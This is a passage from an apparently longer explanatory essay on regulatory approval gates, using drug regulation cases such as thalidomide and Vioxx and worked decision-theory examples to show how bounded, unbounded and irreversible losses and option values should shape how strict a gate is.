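# Bounded, unbounded and irreversible losses in the approval of new technologies

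## Approval gates and the kinds of loss they guard against

An approval gate is a point that a technology may not pass until someone with authority approves it or it meets a set test. The best-known gate is for medicines. In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has judged the evidence that it is safe and that it works. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft in a similar way. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2009), in *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence*, call this approval regulation, in which a government regulator must approve a product's entry to the market on the basis of observable experiments.

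Approval gates often follow disasters. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approval regulation of advanced AI, opens with Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine for strep throat that a US company shipped in 1937. The company had checked its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. The medicine contained a poison found in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The next year, Congress required firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. This early gate was weak because a drug could go on sale if the FDA did not reject the application within 60 days, so an overworked official who did nothing in effect approved it. Amendments in 1962 lengthened the period to 180 days and required evidence that the drug works.

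A gate can also exist without published rules. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the US government's current review of AI models as a de facto licensing system. The framework behind the review is officially voluntary, and *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the White House finalised it in August without publishing it.

### Approve, refuse, test further, approve in part

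Officials can approve a technology, refuse it, or ask for more evidence. *When is statistical evidence strong enough?* (2026) models a similar choice, in which researchers who have seen one study of a policy may implement it, reject it, or get a second study at a cost *c*. If the policy's true effect on welfare is Δ, rejecting a good policy loses Δ, and implementing a bad one loses *K* times the size of Δ, where *K* measures how much more heavily the researchers count harm they cause than benefit they forgo. The second study is worth having only if its chance of preventing one of these mistakes is high enough to justify *c*.

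For a medicine, *c* includes more than laboratory expenses, because patients go without the drug during testing. Seidman's 1977 essay on the FDA, *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, quotes a spokesman for the American Medical Association who thought that long trials of a valuable drug could lead to more deaths than the knowledge they produced would prevent.

Testing can also do harm directly. The FDA kept the sedative thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects, off the US market, but according to Seidman, more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets went to 1,200 American physicians under the rules for investigational drugs. The trial was in effect a small release with very little supervision, and about 20,000 patients took the tablets. Women who took the drug early in pregnancy gave birth to ten deformed babies.

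"Test further" can mean two different things. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic model of how to regulate a technology whose dangers are still unknown, distinguishes what people learn as time passes from what they learn only by scaling the technology up. Waiting delays the gains, while scaling up brings them sooner but risks finding that the technology is dangerous when it can no longer be scaled back.

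Partial approval allows a technology only for some users, uses or places. Drug labels can set such limits. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, cite a review of 516 new drugs submitted between 1981 and 2006, of which 81 carried a black box warning, the FDA's most serious, from the day they went on sale. The weakness of partial approval is that somebody has to enforce the limits. US doctors may prescribe a drug for purposes the FDA never assessed, and about half of all use of anticancer chemotherapy drugs is of this kind. Seidman complained of a "simple all or none choice", in which a drug is either off the market or on it with almost no control over what doctors do with it. To avoid that for AI, *Certified Safe* proposes one gate before a company trains a large model, another before it releases the model, and conditions that continue to apply after release.

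### False approval and false refusal

A false approval lets through a technology that does more harm than good, while a false refusal blocks or delays one that would have done more good than harm. Many writers use the statistical labels "type I" and "type II" instead, which causes confusion because they don't all apply them the same way. Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, call the approval of a bad product type I, but Viscusi and Zeckhauser call it type II.

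Carpenter and Ting give an example of each error. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in September 2004, after a trial found that it doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes. In a memorandum, an FDA epidemiologist attributed between 27,000 and 55,000 deaths to the drug. Critics of the FDA point to beta-blockers, heart drugs that reached American patients late. The pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that the delay of one, alprenolol, caused more than 10,000 American deaths a year. Both estimates are uncertain. Carpenter and Ting call the Vioxx memorandum controversial, and they know of no rigorous study that confirms or refutes Wardell's figure. But if the estimates are even roughly right, the two errors can be of similar size.

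Mistaken approvals are easier to see than mistaken refusals, because an approved product generates evidence about itself every day, while a refused product generates none. A table in *The Australian experiment*, a study of how Australia decides which surgical procedures to pay for, summarizes the difference. The victims of a harmful procedure that officials approve are identifiable and the error corrects itself, whereas nobody can identify the victims when officials refuse a beneficial procedure, and the error persists. If a patient dies of heart disease for lack of a refused drug, for example, nobody can tell that death apart from other deaths from heart disease.

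*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulators often favour caution even where it harms the public, because the harm from delay is diffuse and largely invisible. The companies that know most about a refusal may not want to publicise it either. An article from the Cato Institute (2016), a free-market think tank, observes that drug makers hesitate to antagonise the FDA or alarm their investors.

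But this difference in visibility has exceptions. Vioxx was on sale for about five years, partly because heart attacks are common and no single one pointed to the drug. False refusals become visible when patients organise. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, written by critics of the agency, concedes that AIDS patients made officials face consequences for withholding drugs, and Viscusi and Zeckhauser note that the FDA announced a faster process for HIV drugs two weeks after a large protest in October 1988. In a statement to the US House of Representatives (2026), a member attacked the agency for demanding a new trial of a gene therapy for Huntington's disease. Approvals abroad can also make a false refusal visible. The cancer drug Eloxatin was approved in at least 29 other countries before the United States approved it in 2002, so Americans could see what they were missing. If every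 country refuses a technology, no such comparison is possible.

Regulators do not always lean towards refusal. *Putting the substance in substantial evidence* argues that drug regulators have become risk-seeking over the last few decades, first with rare diseases and more recently with Alzheimer's drugs.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser say officials should consider a false approval no worse than a false rejection if the harm is the same, because a patient should want whatever gives the best chance of staying alive. Doctors once offered Zeckhauser's wife a bone marrow transplant for breast cancer that had a 4% chance of killing her and, they guessed, a 10% chance of saving her. The couple accepted, for a net gain of six percentage points in her chance of survival. Even someone who counted a death from treatment as twice as bad as a death from cancer would have accepted, since 10 is more than 2 × 4.

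Common statistical practice implies a far more lopsided weighting. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) reports a result by the economist Aleksey Tetenov about planners who choose the rule with the smallest worst-case loss. In a standard model, such a planner who adopts a new policy only if it passes a one-sided significance test at the 5% level behaves as though adopting a worse policy mattered about 102 times as much as rejecting a better one. Few people who use a 5% test have deliberately chosen that weighting. At the 1% level, the ratio is about 970.

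### Four properties of a loss

The size of a loss and its reversibility are separate properties, though people who want a strict gate often treat them as one when they describe the danger as "catastrophic and irreversible". The 1992 Rio Declaration, a standard source for the precautionary principle (a family of rules that allow or require protection before science has established harm), uses the phrase "serious or irreversible damage". Klinke and Renn (2006), in *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance*, set out criteria that a German government advisory council developed, including the extent of damage, its geographic spread, its persistence, its reversibility and the delay before it appears. Four questions matter most for an approval gate.

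A loss is bounded if someone can state its maximum with confidence in advance. That maximum may be very high. A dam that bursts can drown a city, but the valley and the volume of water limit the damage. A loss is unbounded if nobody can state such a maximum, or if its expected value has no finite limit. Evidence that a loss would be very large is therefore not evidence that it is unbounded, or vice versa.

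Irreversible harm is harm of any size that nobody can undo later, or that can be undone only at a prohibitive cost. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) gives the example of a wisdom tooth, whose loss is permanent but calls for no special precautions. Deaths are also irreversible, but the loss can still be bounded. If a pollutant kills 200 people a year, nobody can bring them back, but the annual loss is bounded at 200 lives. A loss can also be unbounded but reversible. Someone who guarantees another person's debts without a cap has taken on a loss with no stated ceiling, though later earnings could in principle cover all of it.

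Sunstein adds that irreversibility is a matter of degree, since people can restore many things at some price, and that either choice in a decision can cause irreversible losses. Cutting fossil fuels, for example, may mean more nuclear power, which has permanent risks of its own. A false refusal can also cause irreversible loss, because patients may die waiting for a drug that should have been approved.

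A loss that spreads is harder to recover from than one that stays local, because it leaves fewer unaffected people and places to help. Distance protects people from harm that thins out as it travels, like smoke, but protects them less from harm that multiplies, like an infection.

**Does the damage appear in time for anyone to correct it?** Klinke and Renn describe a class of risks, which they name after Pandora's box, where people discover the damage only after its cause has spread everywhere. Even immediate detection is useful only if someone can then act on it.

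### A drug, a reactor and an organism

The table below compares three cases on these properties. The entries describe typical members of each group, and individual products can differ a good deal.

| | Drug side effect | Reactor accident | Self-spreading engineered organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ceiling** | The number of people exposed to the drug | High, but the radioactive material on site limits it | Hard to state in advance |
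| **Undoing it** | Sales can stop; deaths and lasting injuries remain | Slow and costly for land; impossible for deaths | Perhaps impossible once it is established |
| **Spread** | Patients, and sometimes their children | Can cross borders, but thins out | Reproduces as it travels |
| **Time to appear** | Days to years | The accident at once, some cancers years later | Possibly after it has spread widely |

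With drugs, a regulator can correct a great deal after approval. When the deaths from Elixir Sulfanilamide came to light, FDA inspectors collected the remaining 234 gallons. Viscusi and Zeckhauser report that of 548 new drugs the agency approved between 1975 and 1999, 45 later received a black-box warning and 16 left the market. Some of these failures were fatal, but each withdrawal ended new exposures.

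Klinke and Renn put nuclear energy, dams and large chemical plants in a class they call the Sword of Damocles, where the possible damage is very great and its probability extremely low. People may disagree about the damage even when it has a ceiling. *Prometheus Unbound* (Klinke and Renn, 1999) describes a conference held ten years after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, at which experts still argued heatedly over whether there were more than a few hundred victims.

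Living organisms are the hard case for an approval gate. In 2006, Klinke and Renn judged that nobody could yet estimate either the maximum damage from certain uses of genetic engineering in farming and food or its probability. That judgment does not apply to every product of genetic engineering. The possible loss from a modified plant that cannot breed outside its field has a ceiling, much like the loss from a drug. An organism that can survive, reproduce and travel without human help has no such ceiling, so a gate that treats "genetic engineering" as one category will be too strict with some products and too loose with others.

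### Weighing the gains against the losses

The standard way to compare a likely gain with an unlikely loss is to calculate the expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. Suppose a country has an income of 100, and a new technology has an 80% chance of raising it to 121 and a 20% chance of cutting it to 25. The expected income is 0.8 × 121 + 0.2 × 25 = 101.8. That is more than 100, so by this measure the country should approve the technology.

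Most people would hesitate, with good reason. The income a country loses when it falls to 25 pays for food and medicine, while the extra income at 121 pays for things it needs less. Expected utility accounts for this by averaging welfare instead of income. If welfare is the square root of income, the country starts at 10. With the technology, it gets 11 if things go well and 5 if they go badly, so the average is 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 5 = 9.8. This is less than 10, so the country should refuse. The square root is only one possible choice, and a gentler curve could favor accepting the technology.

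The same arithmetic gives the approval threshold, the highest probability of harm at which approval is still the better choice. But it works only if someone can assign a number to every outcome, and the four properties affect those numbers in different ways. The size of a loss enters the calculation directly. Irreversibility matters mainly because it removes later choices, which a calculation about a single decision leaves out. Uncertainty may even favour approval of a drug that doctors can stop. Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue that, of two drugs with the same expected risk, patients should try the less well understood one first, because they can switch if it fails and keep it if it turns out better than expected. That argument fails for an organism that nobody can recall. If a loss has no upper limit, it is unclear what number to assign to it.

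Regulators routinely approve drugs that will kill a few of the people who take them, and most of us think they are right to. Refusing approval can also have large and permanent effects. A gate should therefore not automatically be stricter whenever a loss is large, permanent, spreading or slow to appear. Regulators need to decide which of these properties should make a gate stricter, which should make it looser, and whether any is serious enough to justify refusal however large the benefits.

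## How strict a gate should be when losses are bounded

If someone can put a ceiling on the loss, the approval threshold follows from a short calculation. Suppose a technology brings a benefit *B* if it is good and a loss *L* if it is bad, both compared with refusing it, and let *p* be the probability that it is bad. Refusal is then worth zero. Approval brings *B* with probability 1 − *p* and costs *L* with probability *p*, so it is the better choice when

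(1 − *p*) × *B* > *p* × *L*, or equivalently *p* < *B*/(*B* + *L*).

If *B* is 10 and *L* is 90, the threshold is 10/100, or 10%. If *L* is 990, it is 10/1,000, or 1%. A technology with a 5% chance of being harmful passes at the 10% threshold, where its expected gain is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5, but fails at the 1% threshold, where its expected gain is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 990 = −40.

When *L* is much larger than *B*, the threshold is roughly *B*/*L*, so a loss ten times as large lowers the threshold to about a tenth. But the threshold stays above zero as long as *L* is bounded and *B* is positive. Refusing a technology no matter how unlikely the harm is therefore requires an argument other than the size of the loss.

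### When another test is worth its price

A test is worth running only if its result could change the decision. The expected gain from changing the decision must also exceed the cost of the test plus the losses from delay.

Approving the technology with a benefit of 10, a loss of 90 and a 5% chance of harm now has an expected value of 5. Suppose a trial would catch 80% of bad technologies and wrongly fail 10% of good ones. Approving only after a pass has an expected value of 0.95 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 90 = 7.65, so an official should order the trial if it costs less than the difference of 2.65. If the chance of harm were only 0.1%, a failed trial would raise it to about 0.8%, still far below the threshold of 10%. The official would approve either way, so the trial would have no value.

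Delay can outweigh the benefit of a test. Suppose people will use the technology for ten years before something better replaces it, its benefits and harms build up evenly, and the trial has no drawback except delay. Each year of testing takes away a tenth of the 7.65. A three-year test leaves 5.36, slightly better than the 5 from approving at once. A four-year test leaves 4.59, so the official should approve without it.

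Evidence arrives gradually, and officials can stop collecting it at any point. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) uses backward induction to decide when to stop. This method works out the best decision at the last possible stage, then uses its value to decide whether the stage before is worth running. Chick, Forster and Pertile (2017), in *A Bayesian decision-theoretic model of sequential experimentation with delayed response*, study the harder case where results come in late and a trial may enrol more patients before anyone knows how the earlier ones fared.

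### What loosens the gate and what tightens it

Large benefits raise the threshold, and so does quick detection of harm if someone can then withdraw the product. If officials notice the harm and withdraw the product after a tenth of its planned use, the loss falls from 90 to 9 and the threshold rises from 10% to 10/19, or 53%. The loss does not shrink this way when the harm is a cancer that appears after twenty years, or when it looks like an ordinary illness, as the heart attacks from Vioxx did.

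Compensation can't undo a heart attack, but it can shift much of the loss away from the victims if the courts or the government can make those who gained pay. This weakens the objection that the formula lets many small gains outweigh a few people's ruined lives.

The objection is strongest when the people at risk never agreed to the risk. A patient who takes a dangerous cancer drug at least hopes to benefit, while someone living downwind of a factory may get nothing from it. Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, wanted the FDA to inform patients about risky drugs instead of banning them, because what seems safe to one patient may seem unsafe to another. This argument partly holds for drugs, though Seidman points out that patients leave the choice to doctors, who rely heavily on what the manufacturer tells them. It doesn't apply to air pollution, because people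 can't choose not to breathe the air.

Doubling the number of users doubles both the benefit and the loss, so the threshold stays the same. But a trial costs about the same however many people will later use the product, so testing is more worthwhile when there will be many users. If they all start at once, officials also lose the chance to withdraw the product after the first few injuries. A product with a small benefit, millions of immediate users and a harm that is slow to appear should therefore face a strict gate, even though its loss is bounded.

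### How many useless drugs should pass?

A useless drug can pass a trial by chance. Regulators usually set the pass mark so that 2.5% of useless drugs do, whatever the disease. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates what this false-positive rate should be to minimize harm to patients. The result is 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, about ten times the usual figure, and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer, which is much less deadly.

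Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) set out the method in the working paper of the same title. They assume that a drug either works or does nothing except cause side effects, and that the two are equally likely before the trial. Half the patients in the trial get the drug, and half get a placebo or the existing treatment. They set the harm to each patient from approving a useless drug at 0.07, on a scale where 0 is full health and 1 is death, based on US data on harm from medical treatment. The harm to each patient from rejecting a drug that works is the severity of the disease, which they calculate from deaths and years of disability.

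They also count what happens during the trial. If the drug is useless, the patients who take it suffer its side effects for nothing. If it works, each extra patient in the trial delays it for everyone. They then choose the number of patients and the pass mark that together give the lowest expected harm. These are their results for six of the 25 diseases they studied:

| Disease | Severity | Patients in each half of the trial | Best false-positive rate |
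|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 1,845 | 5.1% |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

The false-positive rate differs from the approval threshold. For pancreatic cancer, the benefit is 0.71 and the loss is 0.07, so a drug is worth approving if its chance of being useless is below 0.71/0.78, or 91%. Only drugs that barely pass the trial are nearly that likely to be useless. Under the paper's assumptions, about 22% of all the pancreatic cancer drugs that passed would be useless.

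For pancreatic cancer, an untested drug with even odds of working has a 50% chance of not working, well below the threshold of 91%. On the paper's figures, the best trial reduces expected harm by only a little more than a tenth compared with approving the drug untested, because the harm from delay cancels most of the benefit of testing. For prostate cancer the threshold is 42%, so an untested drug with even odds should not go on sale. The best trial for prostate cancer reduces expected harm by almost 90% compared with refusing the drug.

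The FDA's gate was often much stricter than 2.5%, because its default was to ask for two successful trials. Prasad and Makary (2026), both then at the agency, announced the end of that default in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*. They calculate that of 10,000 useless drugs, 250 would pass one trial and 6 would pass two. By Isakov and colleagues' figures, one trial is slightly too loose for a prostate cancer drug and two are far too strict. Prasad and Makary say that few candidates are inert now, because companies understand much better how their drugs work. They add that a second trial doesn't fix a bad comparison group or a badly chosen measure of success. They would still ask for more trials where a drug's mechanism is unclear or a trial has a serious flaw.

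The new default doesn't depend on how deadly the disease is, but another change could allow the standard to vary with it. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) describes draft FDA guidance from January under which a company and the agency can sometimes agree on a trial with no fixed false-positive rate.

A high rate for pancreatic cancer seems right, since dying patients have less to lose from a useless drug, but the figure of 28% rests on generous assumptions. Montazerhodjat and Lo count the loss from rejecting an effective drug as the whole severity of the disease, as if the drug would have cured it, but many cancer drugs add only months of life. If a drug removed a tenth of the burden of pancreatic cancer, its benefit would be about 0.07, which is the severity of pneumonia from respiratory syncytial virus. That disease has a similarly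 small number of patients, and its best rate in their results is 4.5%.

The assumption of even odds matters just as much. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that if a pancreatic cancer drug has a 60% chance of working before the trial, the best false-positive rate rises from 27.9% to 51.2%. The odds also depend on the gate, because a looser one could bring back many of the candidates that companies abandon. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) cites an estimate that they abandon 30,000 for every drug that reaches the last stage of trials.

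Suppose a company has a drug it knows to be useless. Prasad and Makary put the cost of a pivotal trial at $30 million to $150 million. If the trial costs $150 million and the drug has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck, running the trial is worthwhile only if approval would bring in more than $6 billion in profit. With a 27.9% chance, about $540 million is enough. A regulator who adopted the looser rate would soon face worse candidates than the ones used to calculate it. This is a good reason for a gate to be stricter than the simple formula suggests, at least where companies know more about their products than the regulator does.

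### Drug lag

Critics of the FDA call the delay or loss of useful drugs because of regulation "drug lag." The best-known estimate comes from Sam Peltzman, a Chicago economist who studied the 1962 amendments that made companies show that their drugs work. As Seidman explains, Peltzman reasoned that if doctors had been buying useless drugs before 1962, demand for a new drug should have fallen as they found out. He saw little fall over the first four years, so he concluded that there was little waste for the law to prevent, and he valued the waste prevented at about $100 million a year. He put the annual costs at $300 million to $400 million from fewer new drugs and less information, and about $50 million from weaker competition.

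Gieringer agrees that requiring approval may well do more harm than good, but he reports serious objections to this estimate. The number of new drugs fell from about 50 a year in the late 1950s to 17 a year after 1965, but the decline began some months before the amendments took effect, and something similar happened abroad. Companies may also have become more careful on their own after thalidomide, because the public wanted safer drugs. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins published an early critique in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1975).

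The most damaging objection is probably that sales are a poor measure of health. Worthless patent medicines once sold very well. Seidman notes that doctors generally learn little from experience without large controlled experiments, so steady demand over four years is weak evidence that the drugs worked.

Comparisons between countries give better evidence that a lag existed. Gieringer cites a government study that found approval took 6 to 18 months less in four out of five foreign countries than in the United States. To estimate the deaths from such delays, he assumes that if a drug saves 1,000 lives a year, a year's delay causes 1,000 deaths. That's reasonable for a drug known to work, but he had to rely on "best guess" estimates of how much of the fall in deaths from each disease was due to drugs.

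In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge companies fees in return for faster decisions, which gave economists a second opportunity to measure the harm from delay. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimates that faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons led to the loss of at most 56,000. The paper calls the second figure an extreme upper bound because it attributes every withdrawal to the faster reviews and assumes that no patient benefited from the withdrawn drugs. Philipson and Sun value the gain at $18 billion to $31 billion and the safety loss at no more than $16.6 billion.

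But Philipson and colleagues based the upper bound on injury reports that patients, doctors and companies chose to send to the FDA, and such reports miss many cases. The FDA epidemiologist David Graham and colleagues estimated, in a figure that the agency disputed, that Vioxx caused at least 88,000 serious heart attacks, 44% of them fatal, or about 39,000 deaths. If each victim lost only a year and a half of life, the loss from Vioxx alone would exceed the upper bound for all the withdrawn drugs. At ten years each, the loss would be about 390,000 years, more than the estimated gain.

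Nobody knows whether a slower review would have caught the problem, so it would be unfair to blame all of those deaths on the user fees. The faster reviews may well have done more good than harm. But one mistake with a widely used drug could do enough harm to outweigh that good, so a long run of good approvals is weaker evidence for a looser gate than it seems.

### Thalidomide

An FDA lawyer told Seidman that thalidomide would be on the market if it cured leukemia. The FDA has since approved it for multiple myeloma, another blood cancer, with strict controls to keep it away from pregnant women. As a sedative, though, it offered only a little calm, which other drugs could also provide. In the formula, *B* was tiny and *L* was large, so even a small chance of serious harm justified refusal.

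The American trials give a crude estimate of how much harm the refusal to approve thalidomide prevented. Ten deformed babies were born among about 20,000 patients, or one for every 2,000. At that rate, selling the drug to two million Americans would have led to about 1,000 such births. The true figure could be far from this, because it depends on how many buyers would have been in early pregnancy.

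Peltzman tried to compare disasters of this kind with the cost of delaying good drugs. According to Gieringer, Peltzman estimated the benefit of fewer drug accidents at under $50 million and the cost of delays to especially effective drugs at $200 million. Seidman calls the comparison highly speculative. Nobody knew how many disasters would happen with or without the law, or how many major advances it would delay, and Peltzman also had to assign a dollar value to death and disease.

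Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes Charles Hooper and David Henderson, who argue that the 1962 amendments would have done little or nothing to prevent the thalidomide disaster and have caused deaths ever since by reducing the supply of good drugs. They have a point about prevention. The FDA kept thalidomide off the market under the older law, and the amendments' requirement that drugs be effective would not have stopped it, because it was an effective sedative.

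But the older law worked only because Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who handled the application, insisted that the company had not tested the drug properly. Seidman attributes the outcome to luck and to a degree of courage that no system should count on. The amendments also required companies to get the FDA's permission before testing drugs on people and to obtain the patients' consent. The ten American births in Seidman's count resulted from the casual testing that these rules replaced. Thalidomide is therefore a better argument for controlling early trials than for demanding proof that a drug works.

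### Who gets the blame

President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal for blocking a drug. A president would be unlikely to give one to an official who approved a good drug six months early. Gieringer describes the complaint that this imbalance pushes regulators towards refusal.

The threshold formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose an official counts any harm in full but only a fifth of a benefit that never arrives. If the true benefit is 10 and the loss is 90, the official treats the benefit as 2, and the threshold falls from 10% to 2/92, or about 2%. The effect on testing is even larger. In the earlier example, an official who counted the whole benefit would accept a trial of up to three years, while one who counted a fifth of it would order the same trial even if it took nine years.

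Blame can also push regulators to approve drugs faster. In 1979, Congress held hearings on drug lag, and the FDA set up a faster track for important drugs. Oraflex, an arthritis drug, used that track. It left the market in 1982 after it proved toxic to 61 British and 11 American victims, and critics then called for stricter regulation.

The pressure in 2026 has again been for approval, especially of drugs for rare diseases. *FDA's handling of rare disease therapies criticized in Senate hearing* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that senators and witnesses objected to nearly two dozen letters in which the FDA had declined to approve such treatments since the start of 2025. Two weeks later, Bloomberg Law's *US Senator Investigates FDA Over Rare-Disease Drug Denials* (2026) reported that Senator Ron Johnson was investigating the refusals. Marty Makary, the FDA chief, left in May. Axios' *Marty Makary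 out as FDA chief* (2026) lists rare-disease drugs among his controversies, along with vaccines, flavored vapes and abortion pills, so his departure can't be attributed to refusals alone. *FDA 'reset' continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs* (Jensen, 2026) reports that the FDA said in October it would "reimagine" how it regulates these treatments.

Officials face consequences for some false refusals, but people with a common, milder illness seldom know that a company has dropped a drug they would have wanted. As a result, the gate may be too loose for a weak drug that a determined group of patients supports, and too strict for a good drug that few people have heard of.

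## Irreversible harm and the value of deciding later

The threshold *B*/(*B* + *L*) suits an official who decides only once, but most officials can decide again. If they refuse a technology this year, they can approve it next year, when they may know more about it. They cannot always undo an approval, for example once a released organism has established itself in the wild.

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, explains why this difference matters. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year. Sunstein describes Arrow and Fisher's example of a virgin redwood forest that a government could keep for recreation or open to clear-cut logging. The government doesn't yet know how much the forest is worth. It can keep the trees now and still log them later, but it can't get the forest back after logging it.

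In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, an analyst compares the expected value of logging now with that of keeping the forest forever, and recommends the larger. This comparison leaves out the option of waiting to find out what the forest is worth and logging it only if the value is low. Logging now can therefore be a mistake even when it has a higher expected value than permanent preservation. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) explains that this flexibility is valuable even to a risk-neutral decision-maker, who cares only about expected value.

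### The same loss with and without a way back

Suppose a technology has a 30% chance of being bad. If it is good, it brings a gain of 10 in each of two periods. If it is bad, it causes a loss of 20 in each. After the first period everyone learns which it is, even if nobody has used it, and the second period counts as much as the first. An official then has these options, besides refusing for good, which is worth zero:

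| Decision | If good (70%) | If bad (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve now, permanently | 20 | −40 | 2 |
| Wait, then approve only if good | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Approve now, withdraw after one period if bad | 20 | −20 | 8 |

The technology is the same in every row, and its loss is bounded at 20 per period. Waiting is worth 7, while approving now is worth 8 if the official can withdraw the technology later and 2 if not. The official should therefore approve it now if it can be withdrawn and wait otherwise.

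Using the technology in the first period has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If the approval can be reversed, the official gains that 1 and can still make the right choice in the second period, which has an expected value of 7, for a total of 8. If it cannot be reversed, the official gains the same 1 but has a 30% chance of an unavoidable loss of 20 in the second period. This lowers the expected total by 6, from 8 to 2.

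Irreversibility also changes the approval threshold. If *p* is the chance that the technology is bad, permanent approval beats waiting when

20 × (1 − *p*) − 40 × *p* > 10 × (1 − *p*), or equivalently *p* < 20%.

An official who forgot about the option to wait would use the simple formula and set the threshold at 20/(20 + 40), or 33%. That threshold is correct if withdrawal is possible. Irreversibility makes the threshold stricter here, but it doesn't rule out approval. At a 5% chance of harm, permanent approval is worth 17 and waiting only 9.5.

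Many cases fall between the first and last rows of the table. Suppose officials have the legal power to withdraw a bad technology but would succeed with probability *q*. Approving now is then worth 2 + 6*q*, which is better than waiting only if *q* is above five-sixths, or about 83%. The same threshold applies if withdrawal always happens but stops only a fraction *q* of the second period's harm.

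Sunstein discusses a 1989 opinion by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, about projects that US agencies start before studying their effects on the environment. Breyer thought that officials are less likely to cancel a nearly finished project than one that has barely begun, and wrote of an "instinct not to tear down projects once they are built." A successful product also gains users, employees and investors who will fight its withdrawal. An approval that officials could legally reverse may therefore be nearly permanent in practice.

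### Quasi-option value

Quasi-option value is the value of what the official will learn by putting off an irreversible step. *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) defines it as the value of postponing when the official expects to learn something before deciding again, minus the value of postponing when the official can still decide later but expects to know no more than now.

In the example, postponing with learning is worth 7. Without learning, the official would still believe in the second period that the technology has a 30% chance of being bad. Approving it for that period would have an expected value of 1, so postponing without learning is worth 1. The quasi-option value is the difference, 7 − 1 = 6, which equals the 30% chance that the technology is bad multiplied by the loss of 20 that learning would let the official avoid.

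The remaining 1 is what Traeger calls the simple option value, the value of being able to approve later even if nobody learns anything. Traeger's rule is to act now only if the net expected value of acting now rather than never exceeds the sum of the quasi-option value and the simple option value. Here 2 is less than 6 + 1, so the official should wait.

The value of waiting includes what postponing would be worth even without learning, which is easy to forget. Traeger gives an example of a project that costs 1 and has even odds of returning 4 or nothing, so starting it now is worth 1. Suppose a gain next period counts for 90% of the same gain now. Postponing would then be worth 0.9 without learning, and learning adds a quasi-option value of 0.45. The total of 1.35 favours waiting, even though the quasi-option value alone is less than the value of starting now. If gains next period counted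 for less than two-thirds of the same gains now, it would be better to start at once.

The opposite mistake is to add quasi-option value to a calculation that already includes it. The 7 from waiting already includes the quasi-option value of 6. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a handbook on cost-benefit analysis, quotes a textbook's point that someone who has worked through the whole sequence of decisions doesn't need to calculate quasi-option value, because they already know the best choice.

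### Real options

Companies face much the same problem when they invest in something they can't resell. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* treats the chance to invest as a "real option", like a financial contract that lets someone buy a share later at a fixed price. A company that builds a factory gives up its option to wait for better information, so the value of that option is part of the factory's cost.

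Dixit and Pindyck measure the option by comparing the best plan when the company can wait with the best plan when it must invest now or never. For the technology in the table, the first is worth 7 and the second 2, so the real-option value is 5. This is how much the official gains from being able to postpone, after subtracting what immediate approval would have brought. The quasi-option value of 6 measures only the value of learning and assumes that the official has postponed.

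*Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) works through an example from Dixit and Pindyck's book. A factory costs 1,600 and makes one widget a year. Widgets sell for 200 now, and from next year they will sell for either 100 or 300 forever, with even odds. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth 600. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth 773. The difference, 173, is the real-option value, while the quasi-option value is 227. A company that considered only the 600 would build now, with an even chance that the factory would never earn back its cost.

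The real-option value is more convenient for making a decision, since waiting is right whenever that value is above zero. If it is zero, the official should approve a technology with a positive expected value and drop one with a negative expected value. The quasi-option value is better for explaining the decision, because it separates what the official gains by learning from what the official loses by delaying. Economists have often confused the two. Fisher argued in 2000 that they were equivalent, but Mensink and Requate showed in 2005 that they are not. The OECD chapter adds to the confusion by using "quasi-option value" for the net gain from waiting, which would be 5 in the example.

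There is little evidence on how large these values are in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of forests in Costa Rica, in which uncertainty about the forests' value justified more conservation. But the effect was much smaller than that of ordinary questions, such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world. A survey about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa found a much larger effect. The compensation people would have needed to give up a year of learning before deciding was more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvements. The survey had only 158 respondents, and it measured how people feel about committing early, which may differ from what they would gain by waiting.

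### When waiting is worth it

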